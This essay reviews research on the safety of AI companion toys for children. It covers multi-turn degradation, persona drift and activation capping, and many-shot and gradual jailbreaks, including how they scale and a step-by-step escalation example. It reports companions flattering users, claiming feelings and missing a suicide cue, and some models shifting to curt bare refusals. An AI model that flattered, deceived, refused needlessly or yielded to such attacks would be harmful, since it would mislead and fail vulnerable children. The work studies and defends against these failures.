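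The absolute rates need more caution. The researchers instructed the simulated users to keep up the pressure whenever the companion deflected or reassured them. On a subset of the settings, changing only the model that played the user raised the unsafe rate from 5.13% to 18.65%, and the researchers chose the most effective model for the main test. The simulated users ranged from schoolchildren to pensioners. Some harms also have no counterpart in a toy, such as infidelity, where a companion in an established relationship expresses romantic feelings for someone else. Infidelity was GPT-5.6 Luna's worst category, with 27% of dialogues unsafe.

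### Real conversations that start well

Conversations with real ChatGPT users are a useful check, because those users weren't instructed to provoke anything. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access. The researchers wrote a code of behaviour for chatbots that prohibits, among other things, unsolicited flattery, claims to have feelings, failing to disclose being an AI, and presenting the chatbot as a replacement for human company. They picked out 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply complied with the code and a later one broke it.

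For each user message in these conversations, 16 other models received the real exchange up to that point and wrote the next reply. Grok-4.7 did best, but it still broke at least one relevant rule in 39% of the conversations, compared with 32% of the single opening messages in the main part of the benchmark. All 15 models tested on both did worse on the conversations.

Much of this is again due to models having repeated chances to fail. A model failed a check if any of its replies broke the rule, and Huang and colleagues say this partly explains the higher rates. They also chose the conversations because ChatGPT had made mistakes in them, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary chats go wrong.

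The changes in ranking are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but eleventh and fourteenth on conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often in conversations. Every model gets more chances to fail in a conversation, so that doesn't easily explain why these two fell so far in the ranking. Something about the later messages, or about having a conversation to continue, must have affected them more.

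Across models, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order. Wang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.73 between their single-turn and multi-turn scores. A single-question test is therefore a fair guide to which of two models is likely to be safer in conversation, though it predicts poorly how safe either will be.

These findings are not direct evidence about children, because the collection excludes conversations that its makers identified as coming from minors. Breaking the code also departs from good practice but is not a proven harm. Still, flattery and claims to feelings would be worrying in a bear that a child treats as a friend, and here they appeared in everyday conversations after a first reply that would have passed inspection.

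### Whether each reply gets worse

Measuring degradation itself requires a score for every reply, which Arif and colleagues provide for younger children. Besides the single questions, they ran 100 scenarios in which a simulated child aged 7 to 11 asked five questions in a row. Twelve models answered, once without any information about age and once with a system prompt that gave the age range. The judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 on content safety, fit to the child's age, emotional support, moral guidance and boundaries, and the five ratings were averaged into a quality score.

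The researchers fitted a straight line through each model's scores, which gives an average loss per turn. The results varied a lot:

| Model | Loss per turn, age not stated | Loss per turn, age stated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.198 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.180 | 0.222 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.143 | 0.168 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.110 | 0.160 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.060 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.001 | 0.011 |
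| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.041 | 0.031 |

Llama 3.2 3B's safety score fell by 0.222 points per turn, or almost 0.9 points between the first reply and the fifth, on a scale with only four points between best and worst. The model comes from the same small Llama release as the one inside ToyTalk. GPT-5 Mini barely changed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved slightly when it didn't know the child's age, so not every language model degrades within five turns. Larger models don't necessarily degrade less, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did about as badly as the 3-billion one.

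Stating the child's age raised the quality of replies but did not significantly change the rate of decline (p = 0.127). This does not show that the rate stayed the same. Some models declined faster with the age in the prompt and others more slowly. This may be partly because strong models started near the top of the scale when the prompt included the age, so their scores had little room to do anything but fall. A child-aware prompt therefore gives the conversation a better start, but makers should not count on it to slow a decline.

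The models also declined mainly by becoming less supportive, rather than by producing harmful content. They increasingly gave bare refusals, especially the Llama models. For Llama 3.2 3B with the age stated, emotional support fell by 0.30 per turn and content safety by 0.11. Such a bear would grow curt with Ella. That is a smaller problem if she is asking for gore, but a serious one if she is trying to talk about the stranger who wants her photo, because "I can't help with that" leaves her to deal with him alone.

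Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B were exceptions, each losing about 0.17 points per turn on content safety itself. Two strong models that were nearly flat overall also declined on questions about sexual content and boundaries. Even with the age stated, Qwen 3.6 27B lost 0.24 points per turn on these questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost 0.26, or about a point each over the whole conversation. Each category has only ten scenarios, so a few bad conversations could account for this. Declines are still worth checking by topic, since an average over ten topics can hide a decline in one.

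Even these scores don't quite isolate the effect of conversation length, because the later questions are harder by design. In one scenario, the child has heard older pupils use an unfamiliar phrase, and the simulated child is meant to ask innocent follow-up questions that gradually push the model towards an unsuitable explanation. Replies could get worse simply because the questions get harder. A simple control would be to reword the fifth question so that it makes sense alone and put it to the same model in a new conversation. If the reply were just as poor, the question itself would explain the result. A better reply would mean that the four earlier turns must have contributed to the problem, and researchers could then investigate how they affect the model.

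### Simulated children and short conversations

In a blind comparison, four clinicians assessed two candidate models for the role of the teenager in Mock and colleagues' study. They rated the chosen model "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. No teenagers took part in the check. Arif and colleagues had to alter the model that played the younger child in their study because it sometimes refused to ask the questions.

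A simulated child can sound realistic without behaving realistically. If it has a goal, it pursues that goal until the conversation ends, whereas Ella might forget about the fox and ask for a song. The tests are therefore probably harsher than an average evening's conversation. But a real child may be much more inventive than a script, and has months to stumble on a way past the safeguards.

The judging adds further uncertainty. In the study of teenagers, the LLM judge agreed with a majority of clinicians in 91% of cases, but most of those cases only concerned whether a criterion applied. On the 58 replies that both the LLM and the clinicians rated, agreement was moderate (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the clinicians agreed with one another no better. The clinicians struggled, for example, to decide when to ask about risk and when asking might introduce a worry the teenager didn't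 have. A different panel could therefore noticeably change a failure rate of 24.9%, even without correcting for the LLM judge's mistakes. Comparisons between copies of a conversation are more trustworthy, since a judge that is too strict will usually be too strict with both copies.

All the conversations were short. The longest ran to 20 exchanges, and the other studies stopped after four to seven turns. If Ella speaks 15 words a turn and Barnaby 80, at 150 words a minute, 20 exchanges take about 13 minutes. A child could easily talk for longer than that in one sitting. None of the studies follows a real relationship over weeks. The 14-year-old who wanted to hear "I love you" had supposedly talked to the chatbot every night for ten months, but the model's context window contained only a sentence saying so, with none of the earlier conversations.

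The instructions in these studies also differ from a toy's. Barnaby's prompt contains both a character and safety rules. The teen-aware prompt in Mock and colleagues' study contains safety rules but no character. The companions that Liao and colleagues tested had a character and a relationship to maintain but no safety rules, so whatever safety they showed came from training. None of the five studies combines a loyal character with rules for a young child, and none repeats its conversations without the character to measure how much of the safety was persona-level.

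## How a model drifts out of its trained character

Tests with simulated children record a companion's answers, but not what changes inside the model between a good reply and a bad one. Researchers can examine those changes in open-weight models. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) does this to study persona drift, a model's movement away from its intended character during a conversation. The intended character in that paper is the helpful assistant that post-training produces, not one like Barnaby that a company adds with a prompt.

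### Measuring distance from the default

A language model processes text in dozens of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which feed into the next layer. Some patterns across the whole list, rather than any single number, tend to appear with certain types of text, such as kind replies or French. Researchers call such a pattern a direction because they treat the list as a point in space and the pattern as a line along which the point can move.

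To find the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters, Lu and colleagues wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, tutor, oracle and ghost. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, and an LLM judge removed answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role. For each role, the researchers then averaged the model's activations over the remaining answers to get a "role vector", a list of numbers that represents the model's typical activations when it plays that role.

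They recorded the default assistant's activations the same way, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors, which were computed only from answers in which the model fully played its role.

Suppose an activation had just two numbers, which averaged (5, 5) for the default assistant and (2, 1) for the roles. The difference is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) scaled to a length of 1. A reply's score on this axis is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The default assistant scores 7 and the average role scores 2, so a higher score means a more assistant-like reply.

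Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without using the default assistant. In all three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), this direction ran from characters like bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and the default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. This suggests that the axis is meaningful, which the two averages used to define it could not show, since one can draw a line between any two averages.

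Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes its behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. After they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, lasting up to 15 turns, and gave the model under test no system prompt. The model stayed near its default when it helped with code or writing, but moved much further away in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened with all three models tested, whichever of three other models played the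 user.

Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the model near its default. It moved away when users disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed it to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience is like, or asked it to write in a particular voice. In one emotional disclosure, a user described how badly their hands had shaken in a pottery class, without asking for anything unsafe.

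In a separate case study, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience they were afraid to share with anyone else. Qwen's position moved slowly away from the default during the conversation. When the user declared that they would never talk to anyone else again, Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever", and missed a possible allusion to suicide. A lonely child might say something very similar to a companion. But this is a single conversation chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

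### Distance and harm

Lu and colleagues tested whether Qwen gave more harmful replies when it was further from its default. They gave it each of the 275 roles with each of ten harmless questions, which made 2,750 opening turns, and followed every opening with each of 440 harmful requests, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often the reply to the harmful request was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

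That relationship is moderate. Distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers, based on the squared correlations. Much of the rest presumably depends on which character the model is playing. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Harmful answers very rarely followed replies close to the default and only sometimes followed those far from it, so moving away from the assistant seems to make bad behaviour possible but not inevitable.

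### What this suggests for companions

None of these experiments involved a children's companion, so applying them to Barnaby is an inference. A talking bear would probably start the evening some way from the default, since fantastical characters are at the far end of the axis. Ella's conversation would then contain many of the kinds of messages that move a model further away. Companion users routinely disclose distress and personal struggles, according to *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026). About a third of the children in ToyTalk asked the toy whether it liked them, which is a child's version of asking a model about its inner life. A child who requests a bedtime story is also asking the model to write in a voice.

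A homework helper is less prone to drift than a companion, because tutors are near the assistant end, at least in Llama, and homework consists mostly of bounded tasks and explanations.

The inference supports the third premise of the argument against persona-level safety, that ordinary children's conversations change the context in harmful ways, but it is weaker than it may look. Barnaby is much more like the angel than the demon, and instructions to be careful may matter more than his distance from the default. The harmful requests also came from a collection of jailbreaks, and a model that refuses to explain ransomware from any position on the axis could still promise to keep Ella's secret.

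### Does drift build up, or does it follow the latest message?

The word "drift" suggests that a model moves a little further away with every turn. In Anthropic's summary for general readers (three of the paper's five authors work at the company), emotional and philosophical conversations make the model "steadily drift away". An alternative is that each reply mostly reflects what the user has just said. The two possibilities predict different positions if Ella sends three sad messages and then asks about her homework. In this made-up example, 0 is the default:

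| Ella's message | Position if drift accumulates | Position if the latest message decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | −1 | −3 |
| Sad | −2 | −3 |
| Sad | −3 | −3 |
| Homework question | −2 | 0 |

Lu and colleagues tested whether drift accumulates over a conversation or depends on the latest message. They converted about 15,000 user messages into numbers representing their meaning, then used those numbers to predict the next reply's position and its change from the previous reply. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation (R²) in position, but only 10% of the variation in the change. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of accumulation, in which each message adds a fixed step and the type of message would therefore predict the change.

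Earlier turns may still matter, though. The data combined all four kinds of conversation, and the latest message can indicate which kind it came from. A message about someone's shaking hands, for example, probably came from a therapy-like conversation. The latest message would therefore predict the model's position well even if that position depended on the whole conversation. The simulated users also responded to the model's earlier replies, so a warm reply could invite a more intimate message, which would move the model further.

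One case study suggests that both the recent messages and the earlier text matter. A user told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and it moved far from its default. A series of ordinary how-to questions gradually brought it back. When the user then asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently given unethical information before. The return took several questions, so the earlier text still had some influence.

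The best way to separate the two is to ask the same question after different conversations. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with real coding sessions. The researchers copied a session at various points and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like it was. An answer that disclaimed having preferences scored high, while one that simply chose Python scored low.

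Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The earlier conversation therefore affects the score even when the latest message is identical. Across 57 sessions, the effect was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and later shrank slightly. Shuffling the session or replacing it with an unrelated one made little difference, so the effect depended on the kind of text in the context rather than a particular series of steps.

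In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) also found that drift levels off. They compared the word probabilities of three open models with those of GPT-4.1 over conversations of eight to ten turns. The differences fluctuated around a stable level for each model, and reminders of the original goal lowered that level. The conversations were task-based and had no emotional content, so the results are weak evidence of where the level would be for a companion.

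These results suggest that the latest message has a large effect on drift and that the earlier conversation sets a background level fairly quickly. For Barnaby, this would mean that one frightened confession in the first minute could matter more than an hour of stories about foxes. A safety test that only lengthened conversations would miss this, so testers should also ask the same risky question straight after a confession and straight after a homework problem.

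### When a character fades back to the default

A character created by a prompt can also fade back toward the default assistant. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, found that LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 followed their system prompts noticeably less well within eight rounds of conversation. They attributed this partly to attention decay, in which the model gives the system prompt a smaller share of its attention as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later work in which models gradually dropped a user's instructions and returned to their default responses.

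The most important evidence for companions comes from *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), which gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Each dialogue ran for more than 100 rounds, and each model was asked the same test questions at ten points along the way. As the dialogues went on, the models stayed in character less, and their answers became more like those they gave without a character.

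The models also became safer by the usual measure, refusing more unsafe requests as the dialogue went on. At the start, models playing a character complied with such requests more often than the same models without one, but their refusal rate gradually approached that of the plain assistant. Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat, for example, answered a question about hurting someone at the beginning but refused it after 102 rounds. If companions behaved like this, they would become safer over a long conversation.

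This may not carry over to Barnaby. Several of the characters were villains, so fading removed a bad influence, whereas Barnaby's prompt contains the rules that make him suitable for a seven-year-old. In KORA's tests, models without a child-aware prompt failed nearly half of the scenarios. If Barnaby faded back to the model's default character, he might be more likely to refuse to explain how to hurt someone, but also more likely to answer Ella as if she were an adult. The dialogues also contained interview questions and everyday tasks rather than confidences. Fading was weaker when the conversation was about the character, as conversations with a companion often are.

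Barnaby's safety could therefore weaken in two ways. Emotional talk might move the model further from the trained assistant and its habits of refusal, and the length of the conversation might make the model follow its instructions about children less closely. A test that counts only refusals of harmful requests could record the second problem as an improvement.

A software fault can remove the persona instructions altogether. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that had suddenly begun to refer to Paul as someone else. He traced the problem to software that sent the persona only when a session began. When he reproduced this fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed, including all 10 that had only a single automated check, and putting the persona back restored Paul. He had first suspected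 that repeated automated checks had worn the character away, but with the persona in the system prompt at every turn, he found no failures in 46 attempts, including an exact replay of the incident.

The loss of the prompt could be hard to notice. Among agents that seemed to have recovered after the user corrected them, only 1 of the 18 without the prompt still presented itself as Paul when asked who was speaking, compared with all 17 that had kept it. After a rich exchange with a person, the conversation alone kept Paul in character in all 20 sessions without the prompt. If Barnaby's software lost his prompt, he might still sound like a bear for some time without the rules about children, and Ella's parents probably wouldn't notice. This was one model in an unusual setting, but it shows that a maker should check that the full prompt reaches the model at every turn.

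### Holding a model near its default

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by changing the activations while the model writes, a method they call activation capping. It sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and raises any activation that falls below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position on the axis, and τ is the minimum. In the two-number example, v is (0.6, 0.8), and τ could be 7, the default assistant's position. A reply with the activation (−2, 4) has position −1.2 + 3.2 = 2, which is 5 below the minimum. The formula adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), giving (1, 8), whose position is 0.6 + 6.4 = 7. An activation at position 8 would not change, because 8 − 7 = 1 and the smaller of 1 and 0 is 0.

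The researchers applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set it at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded, which was close to the default assistant's average. On 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with a persona designed to comply, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Without capping, these attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed even after a 60% cut. The researchers also used these attacks to choose the best settings, so the method might do somewhat worse on new ones.

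Capping improved the emotional conversations too. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages from the trauma conversation with capping on, Qwen was still supportive but suggested that the user contact other people. That is closer to what a parent would want from Barnaby.

It is less clear whether capping would suit a companion. A bear's ordinary replies would probably fall below a minimum based on the default assistant, so the cap would alter nearly all of them and might make Barnaby sound like a general-purpose assistant. But Qwen still played the information broker under the cap while refusing or redirecting the harmful requests, so capping doesn't necessarily remove a character. Capping also requires access to the model's internals, which a toy company doesn't have if it only exchanges text with another company's model.

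Language is another limit. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis for Qwen in 31 languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, where 1 means the same direction. In all 30 other languages, the model's default fell below the minimum calibrated in English, so the cap would interfere even when nothing was wrong. A toy sold in several countries would probably need a separate calibration for each language.

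The axis also doesn't capture every kind of drift. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations back towards the assistant end after a coding session, using a simpler form of steering than capping. The activations moved back, but the answers did not become more assistant-like. A short reminder in the conversation worked much better. In tests on Claude Sonnet 5, it raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. Unrelated exchanges in the same format raised it to about 2, so part of the benefit came from interrupting the conversation. But the reminder described the model as an AI assistant without preferences, which would stop it from playing Barnaby. A reminder that Barnaby is a careful bear talking to a seven-year-old might work as well, but it would need its own test.

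### How general drift is

ContextEcho shows that some newer models also drift, while others hardly do. Among models tested in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 lost 1.20 points out of 3, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 0.16 and GPT-6 lost almost nothing. Llama 3.3 70B also hardly changed after a coding session, although it drifted in Lu and colleagues' emotional conversations. A model can apparently be stable in one kind of conversation and not in another, so a maker can't rely on a general reputation for stability.

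The size of the effect also depends heavily on who judges it. Across the 57 sessions, the main judge found an average loss of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but a panel of five judges found a loss of only 0.037. The 23-model comparison used a session that Claude had originally written, so some models may have copied Claude's more personal style rather than drifted on their own. A stated preference for Python is also harmless. These results are good evidence that context changes how a model presents itself, but not that it makes the model unsafe for children.

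A model's drift can also depend on its conversation partner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), language models debated controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation tended to end in a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. The researchers call these end points attractor states. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

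This complicates any test in which a language model plays the user, including Lu and colleagues' tests and most tests with simulated children. Some of the measured drift may come from the simulated user's style, which a real seven-year-old would not share. Lu and colleagues reduced this risk by using three different models as users and having a person read every transcript, but they note that a study with real people is still needed.

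Their three models are also well behind today's best. Each either had no training in step-by-step reasoning or was tested with it turned off, and outsiders can't measure the axis in closed models such as GPT-6. But toys often run on small open models, as ToyTalk does, so researchers could run a more relevant experiment on one of those. They could give it Barnaby's prompt, replay children's messages from logs used with consent, and record both its position on the axis and the safety of each reply.

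## Many-shot and gradual jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a deliberate attempt to get an answer that a model's safety training should prevent. Some jailbreaks work entirely through what the context contains, and researchers have studied these much more thoroughly than children's conversations. Nobody in the emotional conversations that shifted Lu and colleagues' models was attempting a jailbreak. If an ordinary conversation can set off the same mechanism, the jailbreak research supports the premise that children's conversations make companions less safe, but if the mechanism needs an attacker, the research is mostly irrelevant to Ella.

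A many-shot jailbreak fills the model's context with many examples of unsafe answers, so that the model answers the next question unsafely too. The attack depends on the number of examples. "Many-shot Jailbreaking," the paper that introduced it, put the examples in random order, and the attack still worked. A gradual jailbreak reaches an unsafe answer through a series of requests that each look harmless, so it depends on their order. Shuffling them would often put the most blatant request first, when the model is most likely to refuse it.

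### How the number of examples matters

Language models can pick up a task from examples in their context, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, a model shown a few English words with their French translations will usually translate the next word without being told to. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) showed that in-context learning can override safety training. They filled a prompt with invented exchanges, sometimes hundreds, in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and ended it with a new harmful question. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently on tasks ranging from insults to violent content. On questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for all five models tested. The attack had only recently become possible, because context windows grew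 during 2023 from the length of a long essay to that of several novels.

The effect follows a simple formula. It uses the negative log-likelihood of an unsafe reply, or its "surprise", which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the reply. A probability of 37% corresponds to a surprise of 1, and a probability of 2% to a surprise of about 4. Anil and colleagues found that the average surprise falls with the number of examples, n, according to a power law:

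surprise ≈ C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve, α determines how fast surprise falls as the number of examples grows, and K is a floor that no number of examples can lower. With K left out and invented values of C = 8 and α = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Examples | Surprise | Probability of the unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
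| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

Every time the number of examples quadruples, the surprise halves. A test that stopped at four examples would produce the unsafe reply about once in 50 attempts and could easily miss the problem. If the floor, K, were 1, the probability of the unsafe reply could never exceed 37%, however long the attack.

These probabilities are easiest to interpret for yes-or-no questions. For a longer answer, the formula gives the probability of one exact wording, which is tiny even when the model is almost certain to produce some unsafe answer. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the share of replies that were harmful, which was still rising when their attacks reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

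Two of their other findings matter for companions. Performance on ordinary tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, also follows a power law in the number of examples. The attack therefore probably exploits a general ability to continue patterns, which a developer can't simply remove because it also makes models useful. The examples also had to cover varied topics for the attack to work on a topic they left out. Examples about discrimination alone did not lead the model to help with deception, but examples from every topic except deception did.

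The number of examples may not be the whole explanation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that context length mattered more than the number of examples or how harmful they were. Their main tests included a malicious instruction, though. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. At the pace assumed for Ella and Barnaby, filling a 128,000-token context would take about eleven hours of talk.

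### Examples as temporary training

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains many-shot jailbreaking as temporary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each making the answers in the training data slightly more likely. On this account, harmful examples in the context shift the model's activations much as fine-tuning on them would. But the weights stay the same, so the effect disappears when the software clears the conversation.

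The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the same harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples. After one example, the activations resembled those for other harmful questions. After 16, they resembled those for harmless questions. The intermediate cases fell in order between the two. This is good evidence that the effect builds up as examples are added, at least in these two small models.

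The mathematics supports the account less well. In simplified notation, the shift in activations after N examples is:

shift ≈ (η / N) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

Here g₁ is the push that a small training step on the first example would give the activations, g₂ is the push from the second, and so on, and η is the size of the step. This first-order approximation treats the model's response as a straight line, so it is accurate only for small shifts. A shift that turns a refusal into an answer may well be too large for the approximation to hold.

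The formula also divides by N, so it averages the effects of the examples instead of adding them up. If every push equals 1 and η is 2, the shift is 2 after one example and still 2 after 16. The shift can grow only if η grows with the number of examples, and nothing in the formula implies that it does. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is an approximation and doesn't capture every detail of how models work.

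### One safe example at the end

The theory led Chen and colleagues to a defence. If harmful examples push the activations one way, a safe example should push them back. They added one fixed exchange, in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, after the user's question. Its position turned out to matter a great deal. On one standard set of harmful requests, with 32 harmful examples in the context, the attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B at these rates:

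| Position of the safe example | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the user's question | 4.2% |

The simple formula can't explain this, because a sum or an average is the same in any order. Llama and Qwen also process text in one direction, so words after a question can't change the activations already computed for it. The safe example must instead affect what the model computes afterwards, perhaps because a model imitates the latest exchange most strongly. Consistent with this, Anil and colleagues found that putting examples of refusals before an attack reduced its success only from 61% to 54%, whereas warnings both before and after it reduced success to 2%.

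The defence may be useful even if the explanation is wrong. The model still answered ordinary questions. Its score on a school mathematics test fell only from 78.1 to 77.8, and it refused hardly any more of the harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the reported rates without the defence are inconsistent. For Qwen with 32 examples, the rate is 39.5% in the main results but 22.0% in the results on longer attacks. The attackers in the tests also didn't adapt to the defence, whereas real ones would.

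Ella would not adapt to it either, so that weakness matters less for a toy. The content of the example matters more. Chen and colleagues' example ends in a flat refusal, which is a poor model for how a toy bear should respond when a child confides in it. Barnaby's maker would want an example in which a child tells a toy a worrying secret and the toy kindly suggests telling a grown-up. It is unclear whether that would work as well, but the maker could test it easily, since the defence only adds text.

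### Examples as evidence about the character

Another explanation connects many-shot jailbreaking more directly to personas. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) argues that the examples act as evidence about which character the model should play. A safety-trained model starts with a very low probability of playing, say, a psychopath. Each example reply that a psychopath would give raises that probability, until a psychopath's reply becomes the more likely continuation.

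The natural scale for this is log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Even odds give 0, and negative numbers mean "probably not". Evidence adds to the starting log-odds, but with diminishing returns as the examples pile up. Suppose the starting value is −6 and N examples contribute √N:

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the new character |
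|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 2% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |

The probability barely changes at first and then rises very quickly. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to yes-or-no personality questions, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's behaviour on held-out data. That is an impressive fit, though it comes from small models and very simple answers.

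They also pushed the model's activations directly towards a character and found that this added to the log-odds. In the invented example, a push that added 2 would reduce the number of examples needed for even odds from 36 to 16. This suggests that persona drift and examples could reinforce each other. If an emotional conversation had already moved a companion away from the default assistant, fewer bad examples might be needed to change its behaviour. This is an inference, since the experiments used deliberate pushes and not real conversations.

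The two explanations are compatible, because one describes the computation and the other the resulting behaviour. The simple form of the evidence account doesn't explain the effect of position either, since evidence adds up to the same total in any order.

### Whether training can stop it

Developers can train a model on many-shot attacks that end in a safe reply. When Anil and colleagues tried this, C rose but α hardly changed, so the attack needed more examples but still worked once it had enough. With the invented values for the power law, doubling C from 8 to 16 would raise the number of examples needed for a 37% chance from 64 to 256. Keeping C at 8 and reducing α from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise that number to about a billion.

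Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a much better result by training Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some of them attacks and the rest ordinary exchanges and exercises. The curve became much flatter, and in some tests the examples no longer helped the attack. Training raised the share of appropriate replies after 48 examples of harmful answers from about 55% to 98%. After 48 examples of insults, the share rose from about 4% to between 97% and 100%, depending on the judge.

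Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the attacks in their training data that imitated the markers separating a user's words from the model's. Attack length may also matter. They trained on attacks with up to 49 harmful answers or 65 insults and tested on no more than 48. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, which is a harder test of whether the protection carries over to longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery's newer result shows that training can protect a model against attacks within the range of lengths it covers, but it is weaker evidence about attacks several times as long.

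A toy's maker decides how much of the conversation the model receives, though, so the toy doesn't need protection at every length, and a training method that works for 48 examples could be enough. The training did make the model's style worse. When judges compared replies in ordinary conversations, they preferred the original model's more than twice as often as the retrained model's. They rarely judged the retrained model's replies inappropriate, but a company that sells a charming toy bear would want to check whether the training made it less charming.

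### Steps that each look harmless

A model that resists many-shot attacks may still be vulnerable to gradual ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, many-shot attacks with 32 examples succeeded about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the same harmful requests, one gradual method succeeded 46% of the time against GPT-4o and 57% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are now well behind the best, but the gap shows that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses.

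A harmless example shows how a gradual attack works. Ella's older cousin wants Barnaby to tell a bloody story and knows the bear will refuse a direct request. He asks for a story about a fox, then for a rival fox, then for a fight over a den, and finally asks what the winner did with his teeth. No message mentions blood, and each follows naturally from the story so far. A guard model that checks one message at a time would evaluate the last one only as a question about teeth, without the fight that led up to it.

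*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that many safeguards work best when one message states the harmful intent openly. A gradual attack spreads that intent over the conversation, and by the last request the model has written part of the material itself. Barnaby has already introduced the rival and started the fight, so the cousin is only asking him to finish his own story.

Checking the whole conversation would help, but it makes the judgement harder. Many children ask for stories with fights, and most of those conversations are fine. A guard model that blocked every story heading towards a fight would spoil many good ones, while one that waited for clear evidence might act only after the unsafe reply. A rule about the reply, such as blocking any description of a wound, avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on the earlier messages.

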